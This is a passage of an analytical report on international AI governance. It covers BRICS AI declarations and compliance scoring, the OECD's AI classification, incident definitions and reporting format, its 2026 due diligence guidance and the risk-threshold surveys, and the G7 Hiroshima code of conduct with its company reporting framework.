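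The defence is also technical. Nandan Nilekani, who designed India's digital identity system, compares AI with electricity, saying that a country needs appliances that suit its people, not the largest generator. According to Jiang's team, India has moved from large national models towards smaller ones for particular uses. A country that takes this path has less need for thresholds on the most powerful systems and more need for ways to check an AI tool in a clinic or a classroom.

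In their 2025 statement, BRICS governments warned that standard-setting must not become a barrier to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies. The concern is fair, because a $200,000 certificate would be a minor expense for Google but more than many start-ups can afford.

BRICS leaders would prefer the UN to write the rules for AI because every country has a seat there. They argue that the growing number of separate initiatives makes global governance less legitimate. Ethiopia, for example, can speak in the General Assembly but has no vote in the G7, whose rules may still affect it through the products it imports.

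This is a good reason to write rules in a forum where poorer countries have a say, but a weaker reason to wait. Ethiopia's AI institute already uses satellite and drone images to predict harvests and identify pests, and a wrong prediction could cost farmers a season's income. The leaders themselves included risk management frameworks among the things poorer countries need in order to benefit from AI, so by their own account access and risk management belong together. The General Assembly also told the UN's AI panel not to be prescriptive, so governments that want a procedure from the UN would have to ask another part of it.

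### The case for an overlapping consensus

Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov take a more favourable view of the loose BRICS texts. In *Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, published by RUDN University in Moscow, they argue that members are building an "overlapping consensus", a term from the American philosopher John Rawls. They use it for an agreement on general principles that works because each party interprets those principles in a way that is compatible with its own interests. For example, China and Brazil can both support "fair" AI without agreeing on what fairness requires.

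The three researchers looked for such a consensus by counting the words "sovereignty", "inclusiveness" and "fairness", and their derivatives, in the summit declarations from 2020 to 2025. They counted by hand, with some checks between coders, and separately recorded the uses that concerned AI, the digital economy or technology. They also compared regulation in the five original members and studied cooperation between Russia and China.

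In the declarations as a whole, mentions of inclusiveness rose from 11 to 32 and mentions of fairness from 5 to 37. The counts for technology are very small. Sovereignty was mentioned once in 2021, once in 2024 and twice in 2025, and not at all in 2020, 2022 or 2023. The researchers interpret this as sovereignty becoming part of the technological agenda.

Two mentions are weak evidence of a trend, especially as one is about satellite communications. The counts also aren't adjusted for length, and a longer declaration can use any word more often. The researchers didn't count "risk", "safety" or "harm", so the numbers can't show whether members' views on those subjects are converging.

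The theory is more persuasive than the counting. It explains how governments with such different laws could agree on 21 clauses in 2025, and why their foreign ministers could agree on AI while they argued about a war. It also explains why the clauses are of so little use to a safety officer, who can't rely on the word "safe" to decide whether to install a system if every government may define it for itself.

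Agonnoude and colleagues acknowledge a gap between BRICS declarations and working mechanisms of cooperation. They suggest a digital platform for aligning standards and a faster way for members to recognise one another's certificates. Recognising certificates would test the consensus properly, because members would have to settle questions that the declarations' general wording leaves open. Before Brazil accepted a Russian certificate for a medical system, for example, its regulator would want to know what the Russian laboratory had measured and what result counted as a pass. The working group on AI that Russia and China set up in September 2025 may settle such questions sooner, because its tasks include compatible standards and joint cross-border trials of AI, and only two governments have to agree.

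### A perfect score for the Kazan commitment

All nine BRICS members received full marks for their commitment to encourage dialogue on AI in a compliance study by Ignatov and colleagues at RANEPA, a Russian state academy in Moscow. This was one of eight commitments the researchers selected from the 250 that BRICS leaders made in Kazan in October 2024. They checked what each member did about the eight up to 21 May 2025.

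For each commitment, a member scores −1 for failing to comply or acting against it, 0 for partial compliance and +1 for full compliance. The researchers convert the score S into a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1), so 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. AI received nine scores of +1, for an average of 100%, compared with an average of 76% for digital subjects from 2011 to 2023.

To earn +1 on AI, a member had to promote dialogue within BRICS, use AI to help development, and act on at least one of four risks: malicious use, misinformation, leaks of private information, and discrimination. A member that missed any of these three requirements should get 0. The rule is sensible, but it measures activity. A country could earn +1 with a conference, a farming project and a national law on deepfakes without bringing the bloc any closer to a common way of assessing risk.

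The researchers also seem to have applied the rule generously. For Brazil they cite the Senate's approval in December 2024 of a bill with stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which clearly concerns risk even though it was not yet law. For Russia they cite a programme of free technology courses for school pupils, a new round of funding for AI research centres, and a BRICS meeting on industrial cooperation where members discussed AI in national languages and control over data. Unless the discussion at that meeting counts as protecting privacy, none of the three deals with any of the four risks, and Russia should have scored 50%.

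## The OECD's expert groups: classification, incident reporting and due diligence

The OECD set up its first expert group on AI in 2018, five years before BRICS announced its study group. Since then it has published a classification of AI systems, a format for reporting AI incidents and, in 2026, a due diligence procedure for companies. Only the due diligence procedure describes how a named user should go from identifying a risk to deciding what to do about it, and each company still sets its own limits.

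### From principles to a permanent partnership

The 2018 group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. It proposed principles that OECD governments adopted in May 2019. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them.

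The OECD AI Principles call for AI that is human-centred, fair, transparent, explainable, robust, secure, safe and accountable. Governments seem to have wanted more than a statement of principles. After revising the principles in May 2024, ministers told the OECD's Digital Policy Committee to develop "further practical guidance" on applying them, according to the OECD.

The OECD's clearest influence on law so far is its definition of an AI system, which the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, repeats in almost the same words. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition determines which products the Act covers, but the EU wrote its own rules on which of those products are high-risk and what their makers must do.

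Meanwhile, France and Canada promoted a separate body, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which started in 2020 with 15 founding members. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement that ran out in December 2023. Members couldn't agree on a replacement, so they extended the agreement by six months. According to a GPAI concept note (2024), they then considered either a secretariat outside the OECD or a merger with the OECD's own AI work. They chose the merger and announced it in New Delhi in July 2024. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) reported that GPAI had struggled with its structure, budget and mission, and predicted that the merger would help with all three.

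### Governments, experts and staff

The merged partnership kept the GPAI name. Its governments decide by consensus in a plenary that meets at least twice a year, and their ministers meet in a council. Businesses, trade unions, civil society and the chairs of the expert groups may speak in the plenary but do not take part in its decisions. A smaller steering group prepares the agenda. The OECD's older Working Party on AI Governance, which consists of government delegates and reports to the Digital Policy Committee, still supervises some projects. It shares the abbreviation AIGO with the expert group of 2018, so readers of older documents can easily confuse the two.

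Over 500 experts work in thematic groups below the governments. Member governments nominate them and the secretariat may invite more, with no limit on how long they serve. In 2024 the OECD's groups covered incidents, risk and accountability, AI futures, data and privacy, an AI index, and computing and climate, while GPAI brought in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and commercialisation.

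The experts mostly advise on drafts that the OECD's staff write. The staff prepare an outline with the experts, collect comments from the steering group and the plenary, write the full text and submit it to the plenary for approval. For example, three OECD officials, Perset, Aranda and Rispal, drafted the incident reporting format in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). The expert group on incidents reviewed the draft at four meetings in 2024, and GPAI's governments approved it that December. The group's four co-chairs came from the European Commission, NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and a Slovenian research institute, so people who write rules and standards at home helped shape the common format.

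Experts may also run their own projects outside the official programme, but the partnership doesn't pay for them. Experts publish this work under a separate brand after members have had three weeks to comment.

Most of the money comes from the OECD's core budget, to which all 38 OECD countries contribute. GPAI members outside the OECD each pay €20,000 a year, down from €54,000 before the merger. The eight members in this group (Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) therefore contribute about €160,000 a year in total. Canada, France and Japan fund three research centres that support the experts, and the country that hosts a council meeting pays for it. The concept note doesn't include staff numbers or a total budget, so even this relatively open organisation is hard to compare with others on resources.

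### Classifying AI systems

The OECD (2022) published a framework for classifying AI systems, meant to help policymakers, regulators and legislators evaluate a system from a policy perspective. It has 37 criteria in five dimensions. The table applies them to the hospital's system for ranking emergency patients by urgency.

| Dimension | Number of criteria | What the hospital might record |
|---|---|---|
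| People and planet | 6 | Nurses use the system, and patients can hardly opt out |
| Economic context | 6 | Healthcare, a critical function, in a single hospital |
| Data and input | 9 | Where the patient records came from and who is missing from them |
| AI model | 11 | How the developer built the model and how it produces a ranking |
| Task and output | 5 | It ranks patients, and a nurse confirms each result |

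A regulator who read the completed form would see several reasons for concern. But the OECD gave the criteria no weights or scores, and it set no rule that a system is high-risk if it serves a critical function and gives patients no choice, so two regulators could fill in identical forms and reach opposite decisions.

In a two-page overview, the OECD (2022) calls its framework for classifying AI systems a baseline that can support risk assessment, incident reporting and inventories of AI systems. Later, a UN advisory body considered sorting AI models into four levels, from untenable risk to low or no risk. The OECD (2024) replied that its classification could help define such levels, which means someone else would still have to define them.

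By the five-kind test, the framework is a classification, and there is a good case for leaving out risk ratings. Governments that disagree about facial recognition in policing can still agree on how to describe such a system, including who uses it, on whom, and with how much human control. To rate its risk, OECD members would have had to settle their disagreement first.

The best evidence that the classification is used comes from the OECD itself. The OECD's incident format takes five of its eight dimensions from the classification, and the OECD's due diligence guidance recommends the classification to developers as a starting point for understanding risk. Neither shows that a national regulator has used it to classify real products.

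### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD formed its expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. Countries that count incidents need to count the same things, so the group began by defining terms. The OECD published the definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024).

An AI incident is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

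- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. When the hospital's system ranks a seriously ill woman too low, the error is a hazard if a nurse notices it in time, but it becomes an incident if the woman's condition worsens while she waits.

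The definition of an incident includes harm from systems that work exactly as their designers intended, because the harm can result from "use" alone. It also sets no minimum level of harm, so a delivery robot that scratches a car would qualify. Countries that want only serious cases must therefore add their own cut-off.

The four harms closely resemble those in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The EU had been drafting the Act since 2021, so here the OECD may well have borrowed from the law rather than the other way round. A company that reports in Europe will find the OECD's terms familiar.

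### A common format for incident reports

To design the reporting format, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible fields from four sources: the OECD's classification, its portal for product recalls, its incidents monitor and the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of cases. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others they considered essential. Seven of the resulting 29 fields are mandatory.

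| Mandatory field | What the reporter enters |
|---|---|
| Title | Free text |
| Description | Free text |
| Link between the AI system and the incident | For example direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act or human error |
| Submitter | Role, email, affiliation and relation to the incident |
| Supporting material | Documents or links |
| Severity | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or other |
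| Type of harm | For example physical, psychological, economic or environmental |

The optional fields include the date, the country, the number of people affected, the system's level of autonomy, the steps to reproduce the problem and any action already taken. Surprisingly, the name of the AI system and the organisation that developed or deployed it are also optional.

A reporter could therefore complete every mandatory field without identifying the product that failed. A second hospital using the same software could not then tell that the report concerned it. The OECD kept the mandatory part short so that anyone could report, and a patient often won't know which company built the system that ranked her. That is reasonable for patients, but a hospital or developer does know, and the format could have required them to name the company. Perset and colleagues let each country decide whether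 to make more fields mandatory.

They also acknowledge that the format contains no guidance on preventing incidents or correcting their causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, sets out seven choices that designers of such systems must make: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which kinds of incident to include, whether to include near misses, how to enforce reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The OECD's format covers hazards, so it settles which kinds of incident to include and whether to include near misses. It leaves the recipient, enforcement and follow-up to national authorities.

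The format creates no duty to report, so it counts as a classification of events. A government could make it part of a much stronger system by adding a deadline, a recipient and a penalty. When Perset and colleagues published the format, they encouraged national authorities to try it but named none that had already adopted it.

### Counting incidents from the news

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is an online database of cases found automatically in news reports. According to Perset and colleagues, it draws on reputable outlets selected with the Alexa ranking of website traffic, a service that Amazon closed in 2022. For each case, the monitor records details such as the type of harm, the country and the industry.

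News reports are quick and cheap to collect and cover many countries, but an incident enters the database only if a journalist learns of it and a sufficiently popular outlet publishes the story. The hospital's 20 expected ranking errors a year would probably appear only in its own records. The monitor would also tend to miss failures inside companies and harm in places with few widely read news sites. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car, by contrast, could produce hundreds of articles.

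This makes the totals hard to interpret. Recorded incidents could double in a year because AI is doing twice as much harm or because journalists have become more interested in it. The monitor's severity ratings add a further bias because they mostly concern physical harm, so an algorithm that wrongly cancels benefits for thousands of families may not rate as highly as an incident in which one person breaks an arm.

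The OECD planned to let people submit incidents directly, partly because it expected this to bring the data closer to real-world patterns. Direct reports would help, but voluntary submissions would also leave gaps, since companies have little reason to publicise their failures. The monitor is useful as evidence of what can go wrong, but estimating how often it goes wrong requires knowing how many times people used the system, and news stories rarely include that number.

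### Due diligence for companies

The OECD released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026 (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). An expert group of over 100 people from governments, companies, workers' organisations and civil society did the preparatory work. Two intergovernmental committees, one for digital policy and one for investment, approved the text.

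Due diligence here means a company's continuing effort to find and deal with harm it may cause or be connected to. The OECD addresses three groups of companies. The first supplies what developers need, such as data, code, computing power and investment. The second designs, builds, tests, deploys and operates AI systems. The third uses AI in its own business, and could include a bank, a manufacturer or a private hospital. Most of the practical examples are for developers and operators, so the third group gets fewer detailed instructions.

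The process has six steps, which companies should repeat and may carry out in parallel. A hospital using the ranking system might follow them like this.

1. Adopt policies. The hospital makes a senior manager responsible for AI and decides what it will treat as low, medium and high risk.
2. Identify and assess harm. It lists its AI systems, picks out the ranking system for closer study, and asks the supplier which risks it found and how it dealt with them.
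3. Stop, prevent or reduce harm. It tests the rankings itself if it has the means, consults its nurses and has them recheck low-ranked patients.
4. Track the results. It measures whether the rechecks catch the errors and looks for risks that it missed.
5. Communicate. It publishes the main risks and what it has done about them.
6. Provide a remedy. If the system has contributed to a patient's injury, the hospital helps to put things right, for example with medical care or compensation.

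For the second step, the OECD gives four factors for ranking risks. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it reaches, and irremediability is how hard it is to undo. These three make up severity, which the company considers alongside the fourth factor, likelihood. If a patient dies because they were ranked wrongly, the harm is grave and irreversible but limited to one person. When a faulty booking system delays thousands of routine appointments, the harm is wide in scope, but the hospital can repair most of it.

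The OECD has no formula for combining the four factors. If one risk is unlikely but very severe and another is likely but milder, the company should monitor both and respond to the one it considers more significant. It must be able to show that its way of choosing is credible, and the OECD advises it to consult the people affected and explain its reasons publicly.

The guidance also covers harm elsewhere in the supply chain, which a procedure focused on one organisation can easily miss. In the OECD's example, a company developing a system to detect skin cancer buys labelled images from another firm, whose workers suffer psychologically from looking at graphic pictures all day and get no support. The developer didn't cause this harm but is directly linked to it, so it should use its influence as a customer to get conditions improved. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may in time become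 a contributor to the harm, and would then be expected to help remedy it.

Under the strictest instruction, developers should stop development and deployment when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already happening, until they can manage the risk. The company judges when harm is "significant" or "severe". The guidance is therefore a procedure, the fourth of the five kinds, and it lacks the fixed thresholds or reporting duties that would place it higher. It is roughly as operational as ISO 31000 and much more specific to AI.

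Its most distinctive part may be the sixth and last step, on remedy. For each step, the OECD lists corresponding provisions in other laws and frameworks. It found 18 for the first step, on policies, but only seven for remedy, none of them from NIST's framework or an ISO standard. A company could therefore follow the best-known frameworks carefully and still have no plan for providing remedy to people it harms.

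### The complaint procedure behind the guidance

The six steps come from the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, recommendations on responsible business that governments last updated in 2023. The guidelines are voluntary for companies, but governments that adhere to them commit to promoting them and have to run a National Contact Point, an office that handles complaints. The network of these offices covered 52 countries in 2025, according to eri.kz's *OECD Annual Report on National Contact Point Activity in 2025* (2026).

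Individuals and organisations from any country can complain to a national contact point about a company that operates in or from its country. According to the OECD's *2024 National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape* (2025), the contact point makes an initial assessment, may offer mediation and can issue recommendations. OECD Watch's *Complaints* (2024) stresses that contact points must handle complaints even though companies follow the guidelines voluntarily. The OECD expects contact points to consult the AI guidance when considering whether a company has met the guidelines.

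The procedure gives voluntary guidance some force. A patient could complain that a software company never assessed an obvious risk, and a government office would have to look at the complaint. The office could not fine the company or order it to withdraw the product, but a critical public statement might worry investors and customers.

People have begun to use this route for complaints about AI. The Australian contact point received a complaint from an individual in October 2025 and published its final statement in June 2026. AusNCP's *Complaint 42 final statement* (2026) includes an annex of about five pages on AI and contact point cases, which suggests that contact points now have some experience with AI. The complaint came four months before the OECD released its AI guidance, so it is evidence that people use the procedure, but not that companies follow the six steps.

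There is little evidence that companies follow them, as expected for a document less than a year old. Publishing AI principles is an earlier and much easier step, but in a 2023 benchmark cited by the OECD, only 47 of 150 companies (31%) had done so, 14 of them after investors pressed for it. Australia's contact point has promoted the guidance to businesses, and its notice from early 2026 mentions an online tool, planned for the middle of the year, to help them compare the guidance with national frameworks (OECD).

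OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that monitors the guidelines, had lobbied for a stronger text. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch welcomes the six steps and the emphasis on consulting affected people. Its main complaint is that the OECD failed to list and illustrate the wide range of harm that AI can do to human rights, workers and the environment. It also wanted more on governments as users and potential misusers of AI.

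The OECD says it avoided a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would not go out of date. The guidance does give eight examples of high-risk uses, including credit scoring, police surveillance and asylum decisions, and it advises companies to consider leaving countries where they can't respect human rights. OECD Watch's criticism therefore goes a little too far. Still, a small company without a human rights specialist would find it easier to assess risks if the guidance described them in detail, and the OECD could have updated a list from time to time.

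### The search for risk thresholds

A company that follows the guidance still has to decide how much risk is too much. In 2024 the OECD explored whether companies could use thresholds to decide this for the most advanced AI. According to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, 27 countries had agreed on the goal of identifying such thresholds.

The OECD ran a public consultation with six open questions, including whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate and what to require of systems that exceeded a limit (OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Forty-five people replied. In parallel, it invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the results in a white paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

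Experts rated each statement from −2, for strong disagreement, to +2, for strong agreement. The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
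| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed on the qualities of a good threshold but not on where to set one. They were especially divided over training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation, so a fixed limit soon misses dangerous systems. Respondents from private companies tended to oppose using compute thresholds to select systems for closer scrutiny (an average score of −0.17), while other respondents tended to support it (0.79). Almost a third of respondents were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical.

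One reason for caution is that about 61% of respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Another is that, as Schuett and colleagues point out, they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may have made support look stronger than it was. The survey assesses the evidence carefully, but that evidence consists of opinions, and experts can agree on a limit that later proves too high.

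The OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute discussed risk thresholds further with AI companies, researchers and specialists from aviation and nuclear power at a meeting around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate a comparable figure for AI, because the systems are new, change constantly and have so many uses. Others objected that nuclear power had also been new when engineers first discussed limits for it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of the meeting, ends with open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a system crosses one.

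The OECD does not seem to have set a threshold since the survey. Its 2026 guidance tells companies to set their own risk-tolerance thresholds. This is slightly at odds with the survey, in which the idea of companies setting thresholds alone got the lowest rating of all 98 statements. However, the survey was about the most advanced systems, while the guidance covers every kind of AI, including a shop's chatbot. A shop can reasonably set its own limits, but the experts wanted others involved in setting them for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. The OECD has not yet offered governments a numerical threshold for such models or a method for agreeing on one.

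### Narrow membership and voluntary adoption

Critics often object that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, writes rules for everyone. Its merger with GPAI was partly a response. The new partnership began with 44 countries and aimed to admit developing and emerging economies, according to the OECD (2024). Science|Business (2024) reported that the partnership would focus particularly on low- and middle-income countries.

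Progress has been slow. The partnership now has 46 member countries, and the two newcomers appear to be Malta and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is poor. Senegal is the only African member. Brazil and India belong, but China, Russia, South Africa and Ethiopia do not. An applicant must adhere to the OECD's principles, show a record of promoting responsible AI based on human rights, nominate qualified experts and pay the €20,000 fee. Any member can block an application.

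Partnership members that don't belong to the OECD have the same rights as those that do, including in decisions on the work programme, and the fee is now less than half what it was. Equal rights are a real concession from an organisation whose own members provide most of the funding, but they do little for a government that can't spare any AI specialists to nominate. The OECD writes that developing countries need technical assistance and guidance adapted to their institutions, but the 2026 document provides neither.

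The OECD has a stronger reply on voluntary adoption. It presents the guidance as an internationally agreed, government-backed tool (OECD), and it notes that lawmakers increasingly write due diligence expectations from its guidelines into binding rules. The EU has done so in its directive on corporate sustainability, which requires some large companies to identify and address harm in their supply chains. A voluntary text can also be more ambitious, since governments accept recommendations on compensation more readily when they don't have to enforce them. But the OECD warns companies not to treat its guidance as a blueprint for complying with any law, so they still have to check their legal duties separately.

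Some people outside the 52 countries can also use the complaint procedure. If an AI system built by a French company harmed a patient in Ethiopia, she could complain to the contact point in Paris, although her own government had no part in writing the guidance. If the developer were Chinese and had no operations in any of the 52 countries, she would have no contact point to complain to.

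## The G7 Hiroshima Process: a code of conduct and company reports

Besides writing its own guidance, the OECD publishes reports in which companies describe how they manage AI risk. It does this for the G7, whose leaders welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 and then needed a way to see whether developers were following it. By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had reported at least once. The code sets no common procedure or limit for them, and the OECD doesn't check whether their answers are true.

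### From the summit to the code

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, and assigned the work to their digital and technology ministers. On 7 September the ministers committed to write principles for organisations that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) records that they already had one in mind, which was that developers could publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

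Less than eight weeks later, on 30 October, the leaders welcomed two finished texts, a set of guiding principles and the code. In their statement that day (G7, 2023), they credited the progress to "relevant ministers", so the drafters were probably officials of the member governments and the EU, working under Japan's chair, rather than specialists serving in a personal capacity. The ministers endorsed both texts on 1 December as part of a larger package. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first such package on AI that the G7's leaders had agreed.

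### What developers should do under the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers of the most advanced systems, including foundation models (large models adaptable to many uses). CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* summarizes its 11 actions. Under the code, developers should identify risks, look for vulnerabilities after release, report publicly, share information, set up risk management, secure their systems, make AI-generated content traceable, support safety research, work on global challenges, help develop technical standards and protect the data they use.

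The first action covers most of what a risk framework would. Developers should "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle", with "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should also work towards "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" under the fourth action. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) says they should share evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities.

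Suppose a developer supplies the model behind the hospital's system for ranking emergency patients. It would follow the first action whether it tested the model on 100 patient records or on 100,000. If the model later ranked a dying patient last, the fourth action sets no deadline for reporting the failure and specifies no office to report it to. The code is a statement of principles, although a fairly detailed one. The leaders promised to review and update it, but three years later companies still report against the same 11 actions.

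*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* found that, by late 2024, the developers that had signed a separate set of safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit had not yet explicitly endorsed the G7's code.

### The questionnaire

Italy chaired the G7 in 2024, and its officials asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). Twenty organisations in 10 countries took part in a pilot that summer (19 July to 6 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD members*). The OECD then launched the reporting framework at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

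The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, nearly all with an empty box for the answer. The table gives one question from each section, shortened from the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

| Section | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How do you define and classify risks, such as unreasonable risks? |
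| Risk management and information security | How do test results affect what you do about a risk? |
| Transparency | Do you publish reports on what your systems can and cannot do? |
| Governance and incidents | Do you report information about incidents publicly? |
| Content authentication | Do you use labels or watermarks to identify AI-generated content? |
| Research and investment | What research are you pursuing to reduce social and environmental risks? |
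| Human and global interests | Do you support digital literacy or training? |

In May 2026 the OECD replaced this with the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which is easier to fill in and makes responses easier to compare. Respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them. Many questions now have both tick boxes and space for an explanation. For instance, a company ticks the methods it uses to find risks, then describes who decides on a release, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. The new version also adds questions about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

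An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI member country or another country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. This excludes companies in up to 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a 2026 study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

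The company attests that its answers are accurate. The OECD's staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They then publish the full report on the OECD's website under the company's name. The OECD may ask for supporting evidence that stays private, and it may delist a company that acts against its own report or gives false information. But the staff would mostly depend on a journalist, a former employee or the company itself to reveal a false answer.

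### Who has reported

The OECD's public list contained 25 reports from 2025 and 35 under version 2.0 at the end of November 2026.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
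| Israel | 1 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine did not, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21. Organisations are supposed to report at least every 12 months, but those that reported again were often late. OpenAI's two reports appeared in April 2025 and October 2026, nearly 18 months apart.

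Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are missing from both rounds. DeepSeek does not appear to be eligible because it is Chinese, but the other three could take part. When the OECD launched version 2.0, 55 organisations had pledged to use it, including Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank (OECD, 2026). About 20 of the 55 had reported by the end of November. The others faced no penalty for breaking the pledge and can still submit at any time.

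The host government seems to strongly affect how many companies report. France went from no reports to ten in the year it chaired the G7, and Japan, which started the process, supplied more than any other country in the first round. Recruiting at home raises the total, but it doesn't necessarily bring in the companies whose systems worry people most. The French newcomers, for example, include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Only a handful of reports cover how the makers of the most capable models manage risk.

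### What companies wrote

In September 2025, the OECD analysed 20 reports from the first round. Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds at which they add safeguards, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Larger companies tended to look at risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on their own sector. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* notes that all of the first 19 participants reported several layers of protection, such as secure test environments and monitoring. Apart from some large companies, few used watermarks or similar technical tools to mark AI-generated content (OECD (2025)). These findings all rest on what the companies chose to report, so they don't show whether the protections worked.

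Version 2.0 has produced more useful counts. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying agents' risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. An agent that can only draft emails and one that can also send them may run on the same model, so a company that assesses only the model can miss much of the danger. A regulator could act on a gap like this, even though the figures come from companies' own statements.

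In the main outside study of the answers, Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports from the first round, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 replies to a survey. The reports varied so much that they were hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can later change or delete.

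They also found that the reports contained little evidence outsiders could check. Companies described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. This is the most serious gap for the hospital, because the safety officer might learn from a supplier's report that the supplier tests for bias, but not how often the system misranks elderly patients.

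The survey is weaker evidence than the reading of the reports, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. If those ties had any effect, they probably softened the criticism, so the finding about missing evidence is fairly reliable.

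### Is it a risk framework?

The OECD's blog describes the reports as a practical implementation of the code. That is true of some reports, since a company with a real procedure can describe it. But these procedures are the companies' own, and neither the G7 nor the OECD has written one that others could follow.

The clearest example is the question on thresholds in version 2.0, where the OECD asks each organisation how it defines the point at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" unless the organisation reduces it. One developer might stop a release if its model gives a novice any real help with a biological weapon, while another might stop only if the model could guide the novice through the entire process. Both would have answered the question fully, and a company with no formal threshold can also satisfy it by describing its policies instead.

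By the five-kind test, the questionnaire is closest to a classification of what companies do. It is not a procedure with reporting duties, because a company can stop reporting whenever it likes. Companies also give only a general account of their practices, which is very different from telling a health ministry within three days that a particular system has failed.

A company could still use the questions to write a procedure. If the hospital's supplier had no procedure, the question about releases would prompt it to decide who approves a release, on what evidence and with which safeguards. The supplier would then have most of the procedure's headings, but it would have to find the limit on dangerous errors elsewhere.

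### Disclosure without verification

The best argument for the reports comes from climate policy. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies once reported their emissions inconsistently too. Researchers collected the available reports, a task force recommended a common format in 2017, and regulators later based mandatory standards on it. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

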